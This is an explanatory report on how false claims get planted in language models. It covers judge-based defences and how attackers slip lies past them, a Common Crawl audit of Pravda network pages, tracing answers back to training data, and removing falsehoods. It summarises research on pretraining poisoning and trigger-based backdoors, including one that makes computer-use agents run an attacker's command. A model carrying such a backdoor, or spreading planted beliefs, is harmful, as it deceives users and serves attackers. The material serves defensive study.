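Metales and Grabenheinrich tried four ways to keep a model from learning false claims. The most effective was a judge, a second model that must approve each claim before the first one learns it. With a perfect judge, the learner picked up almost no false claims and learned 86 percent of the new facts. With a simulated judge that made mistakes, the learner picked up nearly every false claim the judge approved and very few others. The defense therefore depends on the judge's accuracy, and an attacker would look for false claims that the judge approves.

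Real judges mostly erred by being too strict. Phi4, a model with 14 billion weights, approved 5.9 percent of the lies about real facts and almost none of those about invented people. It approved 99 percent of the true new facts that came with a trusted source, but none that came without one. Gemini 2.5 Flash similarly approved about 2 of 170 lies and rejected roughly 198 of 390 true claims. Nearly all the true claims it rejected were unsourced. This strictness protects well against the invented bribe, but it would also have kept out a true report of a bribe from the first person to discover it.

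Phi4 was worse at accepting changes to facts it had already learned. It rejected 70 percent of true updates even when given the trusted source and told that the source was correct. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in models that grade exam answers. They replaced the official answer with a different one and asked the models to grade by the replacement. GPT-4o's accuracy on science questions fell from 98.5 to 49.8 percent because it kept grading by what it had already learned. GPT-5's accuracy fell by less than three points on every test, so a stronger model might accept many of the updates that phi4 rejected.

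Stronger judges can also rely too much on official records. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, asked judges to catch answers that cited an internet standard after a newer one had replaced it. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of 24 when given only the text of the two documents, but just one when the researchers added an incomplete official record that still listed the old standard as in force. GPT-5.5 dropped from 23 to 9. A warning that the record might be incomplete restored most of the catches for three of the four judges, but it also brought back false alarms. So a register that nobody has updated since the minister resigned could mislead a judge even if nobody has planted false information.

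### Testing for damage

Metales and Grabenheinrich had intended a damage test to be their main safety check. After each batch of claims, the system measured how well the model still preferred the truth on up to 200 unrelated facts. If this preference declined more than clean learning normally causes, the system undid the whole batch.

The test slowed learning without filtering out lies. With a judge that was right 70 percent of the time, lies made up 14.7 percent of the learned claims with the test and 15.3 percent without it. The test also cut the share of new facts learned from 67 to 40 percent, because undoing a batch throws out its true claims too. It failed to filter out lies because a lie about, for example, who plays the violin hardly affects what a model says about anything else. Metales and Grabenheinrich suggest that testing facts close to each new claim might work better, but they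 didn't try it.

### Why true news looks like a lie

The third check needs no judge. It compares a claim with the answer that the original model, before any of this learning, would have given to the same prompt:

gap = s(claim) − s(model's own answer).

The system holds back any claim with a gap of 6 or more. Since surprise is a logarithm, a gap of 6 means the model assigns the claim a per-token probability about 400 times lower than that of its own answer.

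For example, given the prompt "The finance minister is", a model might assign a probability of 60 percent to Okafor, who held the post when its training text was collected, and 0.03 percent to Lindgren. If each name is one token, the surprise is 0.5 for Okafor and 8.1 for Lindgren. A claim that Lindgren is the minister therefore has a gap of 7.6, and the system holds it back. That is the right result if a troll invented the claim. But if Okafor resigned this morning and Lindgren took over, the system holds back a true claim, because the model's probabilities, and therefore the gap, are the same as before.

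The measurements match the example. Metales and Grabenheinrich report the AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen lie has a larger gap than a randomly chosen true claim. A useless check scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. The AUC was between 0.78 and 0.83 in three models when lies about known facts were compared with true new facts, but 0.53 when they were compared with true updates of known facts. The check held back 77 percent of the lies and 75 percent of the updates.

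It also failed on false claims about invented people, with an AUC of 0.49 to 0.50, because the model had no firm answer that those claims could contradict. The story that Anna Holt took a bribe is more like these claims than like a false claim about the capital of France. A model with no information about any bribe would let a false bribery story through about as often as a true one.

The model's confidence in its own answer, an even cruder signal calculated without looking at the claim, separated lies about known facts from new facts about as well as the gap did, with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.88. So the gap mostly detects that a claim is about something the model already knows. That can still be useful for sorting, and running the check before the judge cut judge calls by 43 percent. But an attacker with a copy of the model can also calculate the gap and submit only the lies that pass the check.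 Only 23 percent of the lies about known facts passed, but each of those was over four times as likely as an average lie to get past both the check and the judge.

### Trusted sources, and planted ones

The fourth check was meant to recover true updates that the gap test holds back. If a trusted source states the same thing as a held-back claim, the system learns the claim without asking the judge. The table shows how each addition affected the 1.5-billion-weight model when 30 percent of the stream's new claims were lies, a simulated judge was right 90 percent of the time, and half the claims had a source.

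| What the learner accepts | Lies about known facts believed | True updates learned | New facts learned | Lies per 1,000 claims learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anything surprising | 100% | 99% | 77% | 257 |
| Surprising claims the judge approves | 18% | 90% | 81% | 44 |
| The same, minus claims with a large gap | 7% | 24% | 60% | 32 |
| The same, plus held-back claims that a trusted source confirms | 9% | 62% | 72% | 24 |

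When every update had a source, the last system learned 98 percent of them. It accepted no false claims on the basis of a source, but only because the experimenters gave no false claim a source.

Metales and Grabenheinrich then dropped that assumption and planted matching sources for 30 percent of the lies about known facts. The system admitted 18 lies per run through its trusted sources, and the model came to treat 29 percent of the lies about known facts as true. Lies rose to 65 per 1,000 learned claims, compared with 41 for the judge alone in the same runs. The safeguard made things worse because lies with planted sources bypassed the judge. Even planting sources for a tenth of the lies raised the number of lies per 1,000 learned claims from 23 to 35.

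A system that counted the Pravda network's sites as separate confirmations would admit almost anything the operators copied across them. Metales and Grabenheinrich propose counting independent chains of transmission, so that copies of one report add nothing. They take the idea from Islamic scholarship on hadith, the reports of what Muhammad said and did, where the strongest reports reached later generations through too many separate chains for collusion to be plausible. They haven't tested the method, and it would be slow to accept true stories, which usually have only one source on the first day.

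### How deeply a model holds a planted fact

A model might repeat a planted claim when asked about it directly but ignore it everywhere else. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested this by planting claims much more thoroughly. They had a language model write 40,000 documents, such as textbook passages and news articles, all presenting the same false claim as true. They then trained Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights, on these and an equal number of ordinary web pages. One of the claims they used was that bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F.

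The models used most of the planted facts in tasks that didn't mention them. When asked for smart oven software, for instance, the cake model could build in the wrong temperature. Most of the false beliefs also persisted when the researchers challenged them. They told the models that somebody had just trained them on something false and that they should answer from common sense, and they had another model argue against the claim over four turns. Some of the models produced counterarguments that cited details from the invented documents. Extra time to reason also made almost no difference. A smaller model's reasoning included 350°F and described it as common advice, but its final answer was still 450°F.

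The plausibility of a false claim strongly affected how deeply a model absorbed it. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. Models absorbed false claims about events after their training cutoff most deeply. Slocum and colleagues trained simple classifiers to distinguish true statements from planted ones using the activity inside a smaller model, and the classifiers failed on every claim about events after the cutoff.

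That makes it harder to find planted news by inspecting a model, because news is about events after the cutoff. But the result is somewhat weaker than it looks, because the researchers picked surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria. The false versions were often that these events hadn't happened, and the model already treated many of them as plausible before retraining.

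Whether the documents cited real institutions, invented ones or none made no difference. A clear statement of the false fact and consistency between documents mattered much more. If this also holds in ordinary pretraining, a model can learn as much from an anonymous website as from a respected newspaper, once both are in the corpus.

A claim in the weights also seems harder to dislodge than the same claim in the prompt. When Sutradhar and Roger put a false fact in the instructions of an eight-billion-weight model, words such as "false" and "wrong" registered strongly in its middle layers. In a model trained on documents about that fact, those words hardly registered, although they still did for other false facts. The trained models were also less likely to abandon the claim when a user said that authoritative sources disagreed. A story that a chatbot finds through retrieval arrives in the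 prompt, so the model may keep some internal sign that the story is false, which would make it easier to correct.

Tian and Rizoiu found much shallower effects in eight models trained on their false sentences about capitals. The models preferred the false capital in 96 to 100 percent of direct comparisons. In a guessing game, each model then answered seven questions, such as whether the capital of France was one of four named cities, and a fixed rule used the answers to pick one of eight cities. The rule picked the false capital only 2 to 14 percentage points more often than it did after training on true sentences. The poisoned models also made more mistakes of other kinds, and Gemma-2-9B fell from 88 to 62 percent correct.

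Differences between the documents probably explain much of this. Slocum and colleagues varied how many different prompts they used to generate their 40,000 documents. Using more prompts hardly mattered for direct questions, but it greatly increased how often the model applied the false fact elsewhere. Tian and Rizoiu's sentences mostly repeated one bare statement. If this explanation is right, copying one story thousands of times might get a chatbot to say yes when asked whether Anna Holt took a bribe, while telling it in thousands of different ways might also affect what the chatbot writes in a briefing on the city's waste contracts.

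A planted story can mislead a model even when its numbers are correct. In a follow-up to their bushfire experiment, Tian and Rizoiu trained models on passages that gave the correct figure of 24 people but falsely described the charges as arrests for arson. Seven of the models' 12 answers contained the claim of arson arrests. When the passages inflated the figure to 183 but described the charges accurately, none did. A fact-checker who compared only the numbers would have approved the first set of passages and rejected the second.

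Slocum and colleagues paid about $80 per false fact for 40,000 varied documents, and models began to accept a planted fact somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. Getting the documents into a training corpus is harder than writing them. At the survival rate Graf and colleagues measured for comments, planting even 2,000 would take attempts on about 1.5 million web pages.

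## Tracing a false answer to its source: an audit of Common Crawl

Suppose a chatbot tells a user that Anna Holt took a bribe from a waste contractor. The user cannot tell from the answer where the claim came from. The chatbot may have just retrieved it from a web page, memorised it from an article in its training data, or absorbed it from a hundred articles that each put it differently. It is also possible that nobody planted the claim and the model made it up because the user's question assumed there had been a bribe.

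### Asking again with search off

The easiest test is to turn web search off and repeat the question. If the chatbot no longer mentions the bribe, it probably got the claim from a live page. If it still does, the claim comes from the model's weights, though that doesn't mean anyone planted it. A tester should also ask about a bribe that no website mentions, say from a bus company. If the model confirms that bribe too, it is just agreeing with the question.

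Dates can sometimes rule out training data as the source of a false answer, without any test. Russian state media reported the supposed capture of Volnoye on July 19, 2026, so a model whose training text ends before that date can't have learned the claim in training.

A truthful answer with search off is weaker evidence than a false one. A tester needs to ask many times and in several wordings. Even then, a claim the model learned too weakly to repeat without search might make it more likely to accept a page that repeats the claim.

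The Institute of the Estonian Language tested 60 models without web search, using 75 questions about 14 Russian propaganda narratives. According to The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?*, Anthropic's Claude models ranked highest and Mistral's were in the bottom third. A Claude model also did the scoring, though disinformation experts checked its judgments. In the Global Disinformation Index's test of data voids, which allowed search, Claude and Mistral repeated Kremlin claims about equally often, although Claude cast doubt on them more often. The two tests used different questions and scoring, so together they are only weak evidence that a model that rejects propaganda without search may still repeat what it finds on the web.

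An investigator who leaves search on will naturally check the links under the answer, but one of Claude Sonnet 5's two ways of searching provided none, so the Global Disinformation Index had to work out Claude's sources from the text of its answers. Claude read more high-risk Russian sites than Mistral but drew its answers from fewer state-linked ones. So the pages a chatbot cites, which are the only ones the user sees, can differ from both the pages it reads and the pages it uses.

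### Pravda pages in the archive

If the false answer does come from the weights, the next step is to look for its source in the training text. Outsiders can't see that text for most commercial models, but they can search Common Crawl, a web archive that many developers draw on. The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), part of the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, tried this in *Pravda in the pipeline* (April 2026). It counted propaganda pages in the archive, then checked whether a large model could reproduce any of them from memory.

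In November 2024 Common Crawl held 37 pages from the Pravda network's main English-language site. A year later it held about 40,000. The site's operators make crawling easy by publishing a sitemap, a machine-readable list of pages, but most news sites do the same, so the sitemap is weak evidence of their intentions.

The starting figure of 37 is probably too low because it leaves out any pages that Common Crawl saved from the English site's earlier address. The network moved to its current domain only in autumn 2024, according to DFRLab's *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025).

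Even 40,000 saved pages are less than a sixth of the 257,800 articles that DFRLab's *Russia's Pravda network in numbers* gives for the network's English site by April 2025. They are also a tiny share of Common Crawl, which adds roughly two billion pages with each monthly release. DFRLab still expects the pages to "almost certainly skew" future models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. The count doesn't justify that much confidence, because DFRLab did not measure how many of the pages get through developers' filters or how much of the text about any one claim comes from the network. The prediction is more plausible for stories that almost nobody else covers, like the capture of Volnoye.

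### What one model could recite

To look for propaganda inside a model, DFRLab gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening sentence of a known article and checked whether it produced the rest. The researchers chose a base model because post-training teaches an assistant to answer its user instead of continuing the user's text, which hides much of what it has memorised.

The clearest result came from an article that RT published in January 2023 about supposed American biolabs in Ukraine. Common Crawl archived the article at least 17 times that year, and Llama completed it almost word for word.

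| Material | In Common Crawl | Llama's completion | Most that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT article on "biolabs" | At least 17 copies in 2023 | Almost word for word | Llama very probably trained on this article or a close copy |
| English Pravda site | 37 pages in November 2024, about 40,000 a year later | No test, as most pages are too recent | The pages are available to developers |
| News site of Doppelgänger, a Russian operation | Nearly 10,000 pages in 2023 | None found | Llama had not memorised the articles tested |
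| News pages of Glassbridge, a group of Chinese PR firms | Pages without their text | None found | Little, since the archive had no articles to pass on |
| Press release on a Glassbridge site | Readable text | Almost word for word | Llama probably trained on the release, perhaps from another site |

The Glassbridge pages were empty because a script loads their text and Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run scripts, which is also why advertisements don't get into the archive. Anyone who counted only the web addresses would have concluded that the archive contained thousands of words of Chinese propaganda, when it contained none of them.

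Common Crawl collected nearly all of the English Pravda pages after December 2023, when Llama's training text ends. The audit therefore does not show whether any model learned from the Pravda network. A small test might be possible with older articles. Viginum's *Portal Kombat* (2024) counted 152,464 articles on the network's first five Pravda-named sites between June and September 2023, but a tester would first have to check whether Common Crawl saved any of them.

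DFRLab's statement that training data "has already been compromised" is fair if it refers to RT. For the Pravda network, DFRLab has shown only that the text is in an archive, and developers may or may not use that text for training.

### What a completion test proves

A completion test splits a text x into a beginning p and an ending s. The tester gives the model p and has it choose the most probable next token at every step. The result is positive if

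output(p; θ) = s,

where θ again stands for the weights. Suppose that on fresh news prose the model's best guess is right half the time. If the guesses were independent, its chance of getting 50 tokens in a row right would be ½ to the power of 50, or about one in a quadrillion. So when a model recites a long passage of unusual prose, it has almost certainly seen that passage or something very like it.

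A model can complete a passage word for word even if its training data contained no exact copy. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 2.8 billion weights. They collected 50-token sequences whose second half the models could complete exactly, deleted every exact copy of these sequences from the training data, and trained the models again from scratch. The new models still completed about 40 percent of the sequences. Many of these had near-duplicates elsewhere in the data, and others were predictable, such as lists of consecutive numbers. When the researchers also deleted partial matches, the models could complete only about 1 percent.

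Llama could therefore have learned the RT article from any site that copied it, so blocking RT's own pages might not have kept it out of the training data. Many RT articles are copied. By April 2025, the Pravda network alone had cited RT as the source of 54,000 articles. DFRLab thinks the 17 archived copies explain why Llama could recite the article. That is plausible, but Meta might have collected the text some other way.

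The press release is a weaker case. It promoted a Chinese state television documentary on the 20th anniversary of the Iraq war, and DFRLab's illustration of it comes from PR Newswire, which sends the same text to many outlets. DFRLab also got Llama to recite the phone numbers of PR firms linked to Glassbridge. Such details appear at the bottom of every release a firm puts out, and models memorise repeated boilerplate best. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which searched for memorised text in a smaller open model, found mostly software licences and similar boilerplate.

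Reciting an article also doesn't show that a model will repeat its claims when answering questions. Any base model will continue a familiar text, so one that follows RT's first sentence with RT's second might also recite a fact-check of the "biolabs" story. DFRLab reports only the recitation. To find out whether the article changed Llama's answers, it would have had to ask about the laboratories directly, ideally in a version of the model that users actually talk to.

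The negative result for Doppelgänger does not show that its articles were missing from the training data, although DFRLab reports it under the heading that the operation "has made little progress in compromising LLMs". Meta's filters may have removed the site, but models rarely memorise a page that appears only once or twice in their training data, so the articles could also have been included without the model being able to recite them. A model can also learn a claim from thousands of differently worded documents without being able to recite any of them. A campaign that spreads its claims this way would probably work best, and a completion test is least useful for detecting it.

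DFRLab doesn't report how many ordinary news articles Llama can reproduce when Common Crawl has archived them 17 times. If Llama can reproduce most of them, the RT result is routine, but if it can reproduce hardly any, something about the RT article is special, perhaps the number of copies on other sites. DFRLab also doesn't say how many articles it tried before finding one that worked.

### When "Pravda" is a newspaper

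Brandizzi's *The Digital Poisoners* gives a much larger count of propaganda in training data, but that count is probably wrong. Brandizzi searched 29.1 billion Common Crawl documents from 2013 to 2024 for pages from 306 domains "associated with the Pravda disinformation network", and found 3,783 in 2013, 879,992 in 2020 and 1,966,501 in 2024. Brandizzi calls this a fivefold increase, but it is more than 500-fold.

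Viginum found that the first sites with "pravda" in their names went live in June 2023, so they can't have supplied 880,000 documents in 2020. The network has older sites, some from 2013, but these have names like Topnews and Lenta and carried mostly harmless local news for Russians and Ukrainians.

The documents' languages fit the network even less well. Brandizzi found that 34 percent of the documents were in Ukrainian and 34 percent in Slovak, followed by Portuguese, German and Czech. Brandizzi left out English because it would have taken too much computing. But the network's Slovak, Czech and Portuguese sites started only in the last days of March 2024, according to EDMO's *Russian disinformation network “Pravda” grew bigger in the EU* (2024), a survey by European fact-checkers. French isn't among Brandizzi's top five languages, although France is the network's biggest target.

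The word "pravda" means "truth". Slovakia has a major daily called Pravda, founded in 1920, and Ukrainska Pravda is one of Ukraine's best-known news sites. Both have published online for many years, which would explain the early dates as well as the languages. Brandizzi doesn't print the list of 306 domains, so this isn't certain, but it's hard to see where else so much Slovak text could have come from.

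Two of Brandizzi's other findings also make more sense if the count includes real newspapers. Brandizzi compared the documents with typical propaganda phrases and classed only 2.68 percent as "hardcore propaganda", a figure given in a footnote. Even that may be too high, since a Ukrainian newspaper reporting on the war would have to quote phrases like "special military operation". Brandizzi also looked at Nemotron, a training dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, and found 30 of these documents per million in its high-quality part but only 2 per million in its low-quality part. Brandizzi thinks this suggests that subtle propaganda gets past the filters, but a filter that recognised professional journalism would produce the same pattern.

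A developer who trusted the list without checking it could delete Ukrainska Pravda from a training corpus. That would remove a large body of independent reporting in Ukrainian and leave a bigger gap for Russian sites to fill. Searching for the word "pravda" would also catch a Polish fact-checking organisation that helped EDMO investigate the network.

Viginum used a slower, safer method, linking sites through shared servers, identical page code, matching browser icons and same-day registration. This also turned up 41 sites without "pravda" in their names. The Slovenian government's *The network of fake Pravda sites* (2025) notes that the fake sites list no editorial office and don't appear in the official media register, both of which are quick to check by hand.

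### Matching answers word for word

Researchers can look for the source of an answer much more effectively when they have the model's complete training data. The Allen Institute for AI publishes this data for its OLMo models, and *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that compares an answer with all 4.6 trillion tokens of it in about four and a half seconds.

The tool is fast because it sorts the corpus in advance. It lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that follows, so looking up a phrase is like looking up a word in a dictionary. The number of steps grows with the logarithm of the corpus size, so a corpus a thousand times larger needs only about ten more steps per search. OLMoTrace finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data, keeps the most unusual ones, fetches up to ten documents for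 each, and ranks the documents by how well they match the whole conversation.

In one example, OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair. OLMoTrace found the phrase in the training data and showed a web page that contained it, along with the page's address. Someone investigating the Holt story would want the same kind of result. But Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn that a match does not show that the page caused the output. The training data may contain the same fact in many other wordings, in which case OLMo would have written the same sentence without that page.

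Exact matching also fails when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes a test in which researchers renamed the variables and functions in computer code. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points below a rival method at ranking the true source, because each new name broke the match into shorter pieces that many other documents shared. News is easier to reword than code. If the planted article says that Holt "pocketed cash from a garbage firm" and the chatbot says she "took a bribe from a waste contractor", OLMoTrace will find the second phrase only in stories about other politicians.

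### Influence functions

Influence functions are an attempt to measure the cause directly. They estimate how much less likely an answer would become if the developer removed one document and trained the model again. Doing that for real would take a new training run for every document, so researchers calculate an approximation from the finished model:

influence(document, answer) = ∇L(answer)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(document).

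L is the loss, which is low when the model gives a text a high probability. The gradient ∇L(document) describes how each weight must change for the model to predict the document better, and ∇L(answer) does the same for the answer. If the two sets of changes are similar, learning the document also made the answer more likely. H, the Hessian, measures how sharply the loss on the rest of the training data rises when the weights change, and its inverse reduces the effect of weights that can't change much without raising that loss.

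Suppose a model has only two weights, the document's gradient is (3, 1), and the answer's is (2, 4). Suppose also that the training loss has a curvature of 1 along the first weight and 4 along the second. The influence is then 3 × 2 + (1 × 4) / 4 = 7. Without H it would be 10, which would exaggerate the role of the second weight.

This calculation is enormous for real models. For a model with eight billion weights, H has 64 quintillion entries. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) used a compact approximation to H to study models with up to 52 billion weights, but could search only a fraction of the training data. It covered only pretraining, so its method would miss a claim that users had planted through votes.

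Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, searched all 365 million passages (160 billion tokens) of the training data for a model with eight billion weights. Even after they compressed each passage's gradient to 65,536 numbers, the index took up 87 terabytes, roughly a hundred times as much as the text. At the same rate, an index of OLMo's training data would need about 2,500 terabytes.

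The researchers' results make it harder to trace an answer to its source, because the passages that state a fact are often not the ones that most affect whether the model says it. For 5,415 facts, such as the country a college is in, a keyword search put a passage stating the fact among its top ten results 85 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for the influence method. But when the researchers trained the model a little more on the passages each method had found, those from the influence method raised the probability of the right answer two and a half times as much.

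Chang and colleagues traced 1,592 wrong answers, and for more than 70 percent of them, none of the ten most influential passages supported the answer. When asked for the language of Présent, a French title, the model's answer was English. Nobody had published anything false about Présent, but one of the passages behind the answer was a website notice that repeatedly said an entry was "only available in English". Even where a passage did support an answer marked wrong, the answer was often right. One such answer was that Ricky Gervais is an actor, while the answer key listed him as a comedian.

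### Results on larger models, and a controlled test

Later work has not made influence functions reliable for tracing facts. In 2025 Ruis and colleagues applied them to models with 7 and 35 billion weights. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) reports that documents supporting the fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55 percent of cases.

Sindlinger and colleagues also ran a more controlled test on small models. For each fact a model had learned, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, they deleted the sentences that mentioned both names and many that mentioned only one. They then trained a second model on the remaining text. This showed which facts depended on the deleted sentences, and they checked whether influence functions would identify those sentences. At best, 35 percent of the sentences ranked in the top ten for influence mentioned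 both names in one training corpus, and 26 percent did in the other, which came from Wikipedia. Many of the other top-ranked sentences mentioned only one name, and some were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23."

The model trained on Wikipedia had learned about 660 of the facts that its training text supported well, and deleting the supporting sentences eliminated only 261 of them. The test was multiple choice, so the second model, trained without those sentences, could sometimes guess from related facts or from how common a name was. Still, the result suggests that finding every page that states a claim may not be enough to find everything that leads a model to repeat it.

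Checking such results by retraining takes a lot of computing even at this scale. Sindlinger and colleagues used 1,730 hours on graphics processors. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, needed about 5,700 hours to check their findings about grammar, even though they trained on far less text.

### Why a planted story is hard to trace

Influence functions don't need matching words, so in principle they can detect a paraphrase. But they estimate the effect of removing a single document. If a campaign has planted a hundred different articles about Holt's bribe, removing one changes almost nothing, because the model still learns the story from the other 99. Each article can get a low score even though together they caused the answer. Grosse and colleagues found that influence was usually spread over many passages in any case, and that it fell to almost nothing when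 key phrases came in the opposite order. An article about a contractor who bribed Holt might therefore not register as a source for an answer about Holt taking money from a contractor.

OLMoTrace and influence functions both need the training data, and influence functions also need the model's weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish neither for their main chatbots, so no outsider can use these methods to find the source of something ChatGPT said. Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1 but not its training data, so DFRLab had to rely on recitation.

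OpenAI could search ChatGPT's training data for every page that mentions both Holt and a bribe. Keyword search did well in the tests by Chang and colleagues, so OpenAI might not need anything more sophisticated. For an invented story about a local politician, the search might return a few hundred pages, which a person could read in a day or two. It would miss articles that used other words for the bribe, and it wouldn't prove that any particular page caused the false answer. But it would show whether somebody had planted the story or the model had made it up.

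## Removing a planted falsehood from a model

A company that finds its chatbot accusing Anna Holt of taking a bribe can block the pages the chatbot looks up, train the model further, edit its weights, try machine unlearning, or retrain it without the planted text. These options range from an afternoon's work to tens of millions of dollars. In its audit of Common Crawl, DFRLab says that a company can blacklist a site that poisons retrieval, but that for text in the weights "the only fix is a full (and extremely expensive) retrain". Blacklisting is less effective than this suggests. Other fixes sometimes work on text in the weights, and a full retrain sometimes fails to remove the falsehood.

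### Blocking the sites

In its study of data voids, the Global Disinformation Index (GDI) gave Claude an exclusion list of 191 sites and compared 34 answers written with the list to 34 matching answers written without it. Sites on the list appeared in the search results for 30 of the answers written without it and one of the answers written with it.

The answers themselves hardly changed. Claude agreed with the contested claim in 10 of 34 answers in one condition and 13 of 34 in the other. GDI considers this too few answers to show a difference. If the two sets of answers are independent, the margin of error for the difference is about 22 percentage points, so the list may have helped a fair amount or not at all.

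There are good reasons to expect blocking to have a weak effect, though. When a company blocks a site, the search tool returns the next matching page, which may carry the same claim. The claim that Volnoye had been captured came from a Russian Defense Ministry statement, which any news site can quote, including sites that no sensible list would block. Blocking also adds no honest reporting, so the data void remains. The explanation in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* would predict a weak effect, but GDI's result supports that explanation only weakly because it rests on 34 answers and a blocklist that covers much more than the Pravda network.

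GDI calls exclusion lists a partial solution and also wants chatbots to tell users when no reputable outlet has confirmed a claim. Claude did this for Volnoye. Such a warning works even if the claim comes from a site nobody has listed, so it would probably be more effective against the Holt story than an exclusion list. It would also appear on a true scoop for the first day or so, but that drawback seems acceptable.

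Neither a blocklist nor a warning removes a claim that is already in the weights.

### Hoping that later training washes it out

Every chatbot goes through post-training before release, which might remove the poison without extra work. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* was the first study to test this on models poisoned during pretraining. Zhang and colleagues pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 percent were poisoned. They then put each model through instruction tuning and preference tuning on clean data.

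Three of the four attacks persisted through post-training. Two were backdoors, one that made the model write gibberish and one that made it repeat the user's prompt. The third was belief manipulation, which planted 50 product preferences and 50 false comparisons, such as the claim that the Yangtze is longer than the Nile. When asked after post-training whether Texas is bigger than California, the largest model answered that Texas was slightly smaller and gave wrong areas for both. The fourth attack, a backdoor meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, did not persist.

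The dose for the false comparisons was very large, at 0.1 percent of 100 billion tokens. That is 100 million tokens, or about a million for each of the 100 comparisons. Zhang and colleagues tried lower doses only for the gibberish attack, which still worked at 0.001 percent. Their models were also trained on only about 5 percent of the text used for a full training run.

Newer results are mixed. Instruction tuning removed most of the planted preference from the larger models that Graf and colleagues trained. But Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that a backdoor can survive longer post-training on clean data largely intact. They pretrained three models, turned them into assistants that operate a computer, and tested whether a trigger would make them run an attacker's command.

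| Experiment | What the researchers planted | Share of tokens | Largest model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Gibberish after a trigger | 0.1%, and as little as 0.001% | 7B | Persisted |
| Zhang and colleagues | Repeating the prompt after a trigger | 0.1% | 7B | Persisted |
| Zhang and colleagues | Harmful answers after a trigger | 0.1% | 7B | No consistent effect |
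| Zhang and colleagues | False comparisons, no trigger | 0.1% | 7B | Persisted |
| Graf and colleagues | Preference for a company, no trigger | 0.1% | 1.3B | Under 15% of the shift remained |
| Hu and colleagues | An attacker's command after a trigger | 0.1% | 4B | 92.7% of prompts with one trigger, 10.5% with another |

In the last row, a prompt counts as a success for the attacker if the assistant gave the command at least once in 32 tries. With the more effective trigger, the rate rose from 13.1 percent in the smallest model to 92.7 percent in the largest. The backdoor rarely showed before post-training because the base model had not learned the format of a conversation. Instruction tuning taught it that format, which made the backdoor appear more often. Documents that stated the planted rule in ordinary prose mostly worked better than sample dialogues, and a filter that looks for text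 laid out as a chat would miss them.

Larger models lost more of the poison in one study and kept more of it in the other. One possible reason is that clean post-training data never contains the trigger, so nothing in it counteracts a backdoor, but it may contain many even-handed comparisons that weaken a preference. The variety of the planted documents may also explain the difference. Hu and colleagues spread theirs over 10,000 topics and up to 50 styles, whereas Graf and colleagues repeated 40 short texts for each pair of companies. Nobody has yet planted a false news story in both ways and compared the results.

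More pretraining on clean text helps somewhat, but not predictably. Souly and colleagues started with models whose backdoors all worked almost perfectly, then trained them on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoors faded at different rates depending on how the researchers had mixed in the poison, and one that weakened faster than another at first was later the stronger of the two. A developer can't tell from these results how much clean text would be enough.

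A company that knows the false claim can also train the model on text that states the truth. This should work reasonably well, because the models' answers in *Layer of Truth* largely reflected the mix of true and false passages in their latest training text, and there is no obvious reason why only false passages would have this effect. Correcting the capital of France is easy because the new text can just say "Paris", but the Holt story is harder to correct, since an article saying that she did not take a bribe still puts "Holt" and "bribe" together. However, in Tian and Rizoiu's bushfire experiment, a model trained on corrected versions of the false posts produced claims of arson arrests hardly more often than one trained on neutral text.

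### Editing a single fact

Fact editing changes some of the weights directly, without a new round of training. In the best-known method, ROME, which Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022, one of the model's middle layers serves as a kind of lookup table. The layer receives a list of numbers k that represents the subject, such as France, and multiplies it by a matrix of weights W. The result influences what the model says about France. The editor works out which result v* would make the model answer "Paris", then changes W so that k produces v*:

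W′ = W + (v* − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

Here C summarizes the lists of numbers that the layer usually receives, and its inverse makes the change affect the common ones less. The formula guarantees that W′k equals v*, but there is no such guarantee for other subjects. If we ignore C and represent France by (1, 0) and Belgium by (0.8, 0.6), Belgium receives 80 percent of the change meant for France, while a subject at (0, 1) receives none.

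Edits can therefore spill over onto similar subjects, and they can also be too narrow. A model edited to say that the capital of France is Paris may still place the French parliament in Marseille, because it retrieves the parliament's location separately. Later tests of ROME and similar methods found both kinds of error, and the damage tends to build up when a developer makes many edits to the same model.

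ROME is poorly suited to removing planted news. It replaces one answer with another, but a bribe that never happened has no true counterpart. Editing what the model says about Holt may also not change its answer when someone asks which politicians the waste contractor paid. Slocum and colleagues tried direct edits and found that they failed to implant facts deeply. A true fact inserted this way would probably be just as shallow, so the model could still repeat a well-planted falsehood once the conversation moved away from the exact question.

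*Layer of Truth* tests activation patching, which intervenes without changing the model's weights. Churina and colleagues gave the same question to a poisoned model and a clean one. At a chosen layer, they replaced the poisoned model's internal numbers for the last word of the prompt with the clean model's, then let the poisoned model finish. They counted a belief as rescued if the poisoned model preferred the false answer before the swap but not after it. According to the paper's abstract, patching reversed up to 56.8 percent of the flipped beliefs. It worked best in the late layers, and swapping three neighbouring layers was not consistently better than swapping the best single one.

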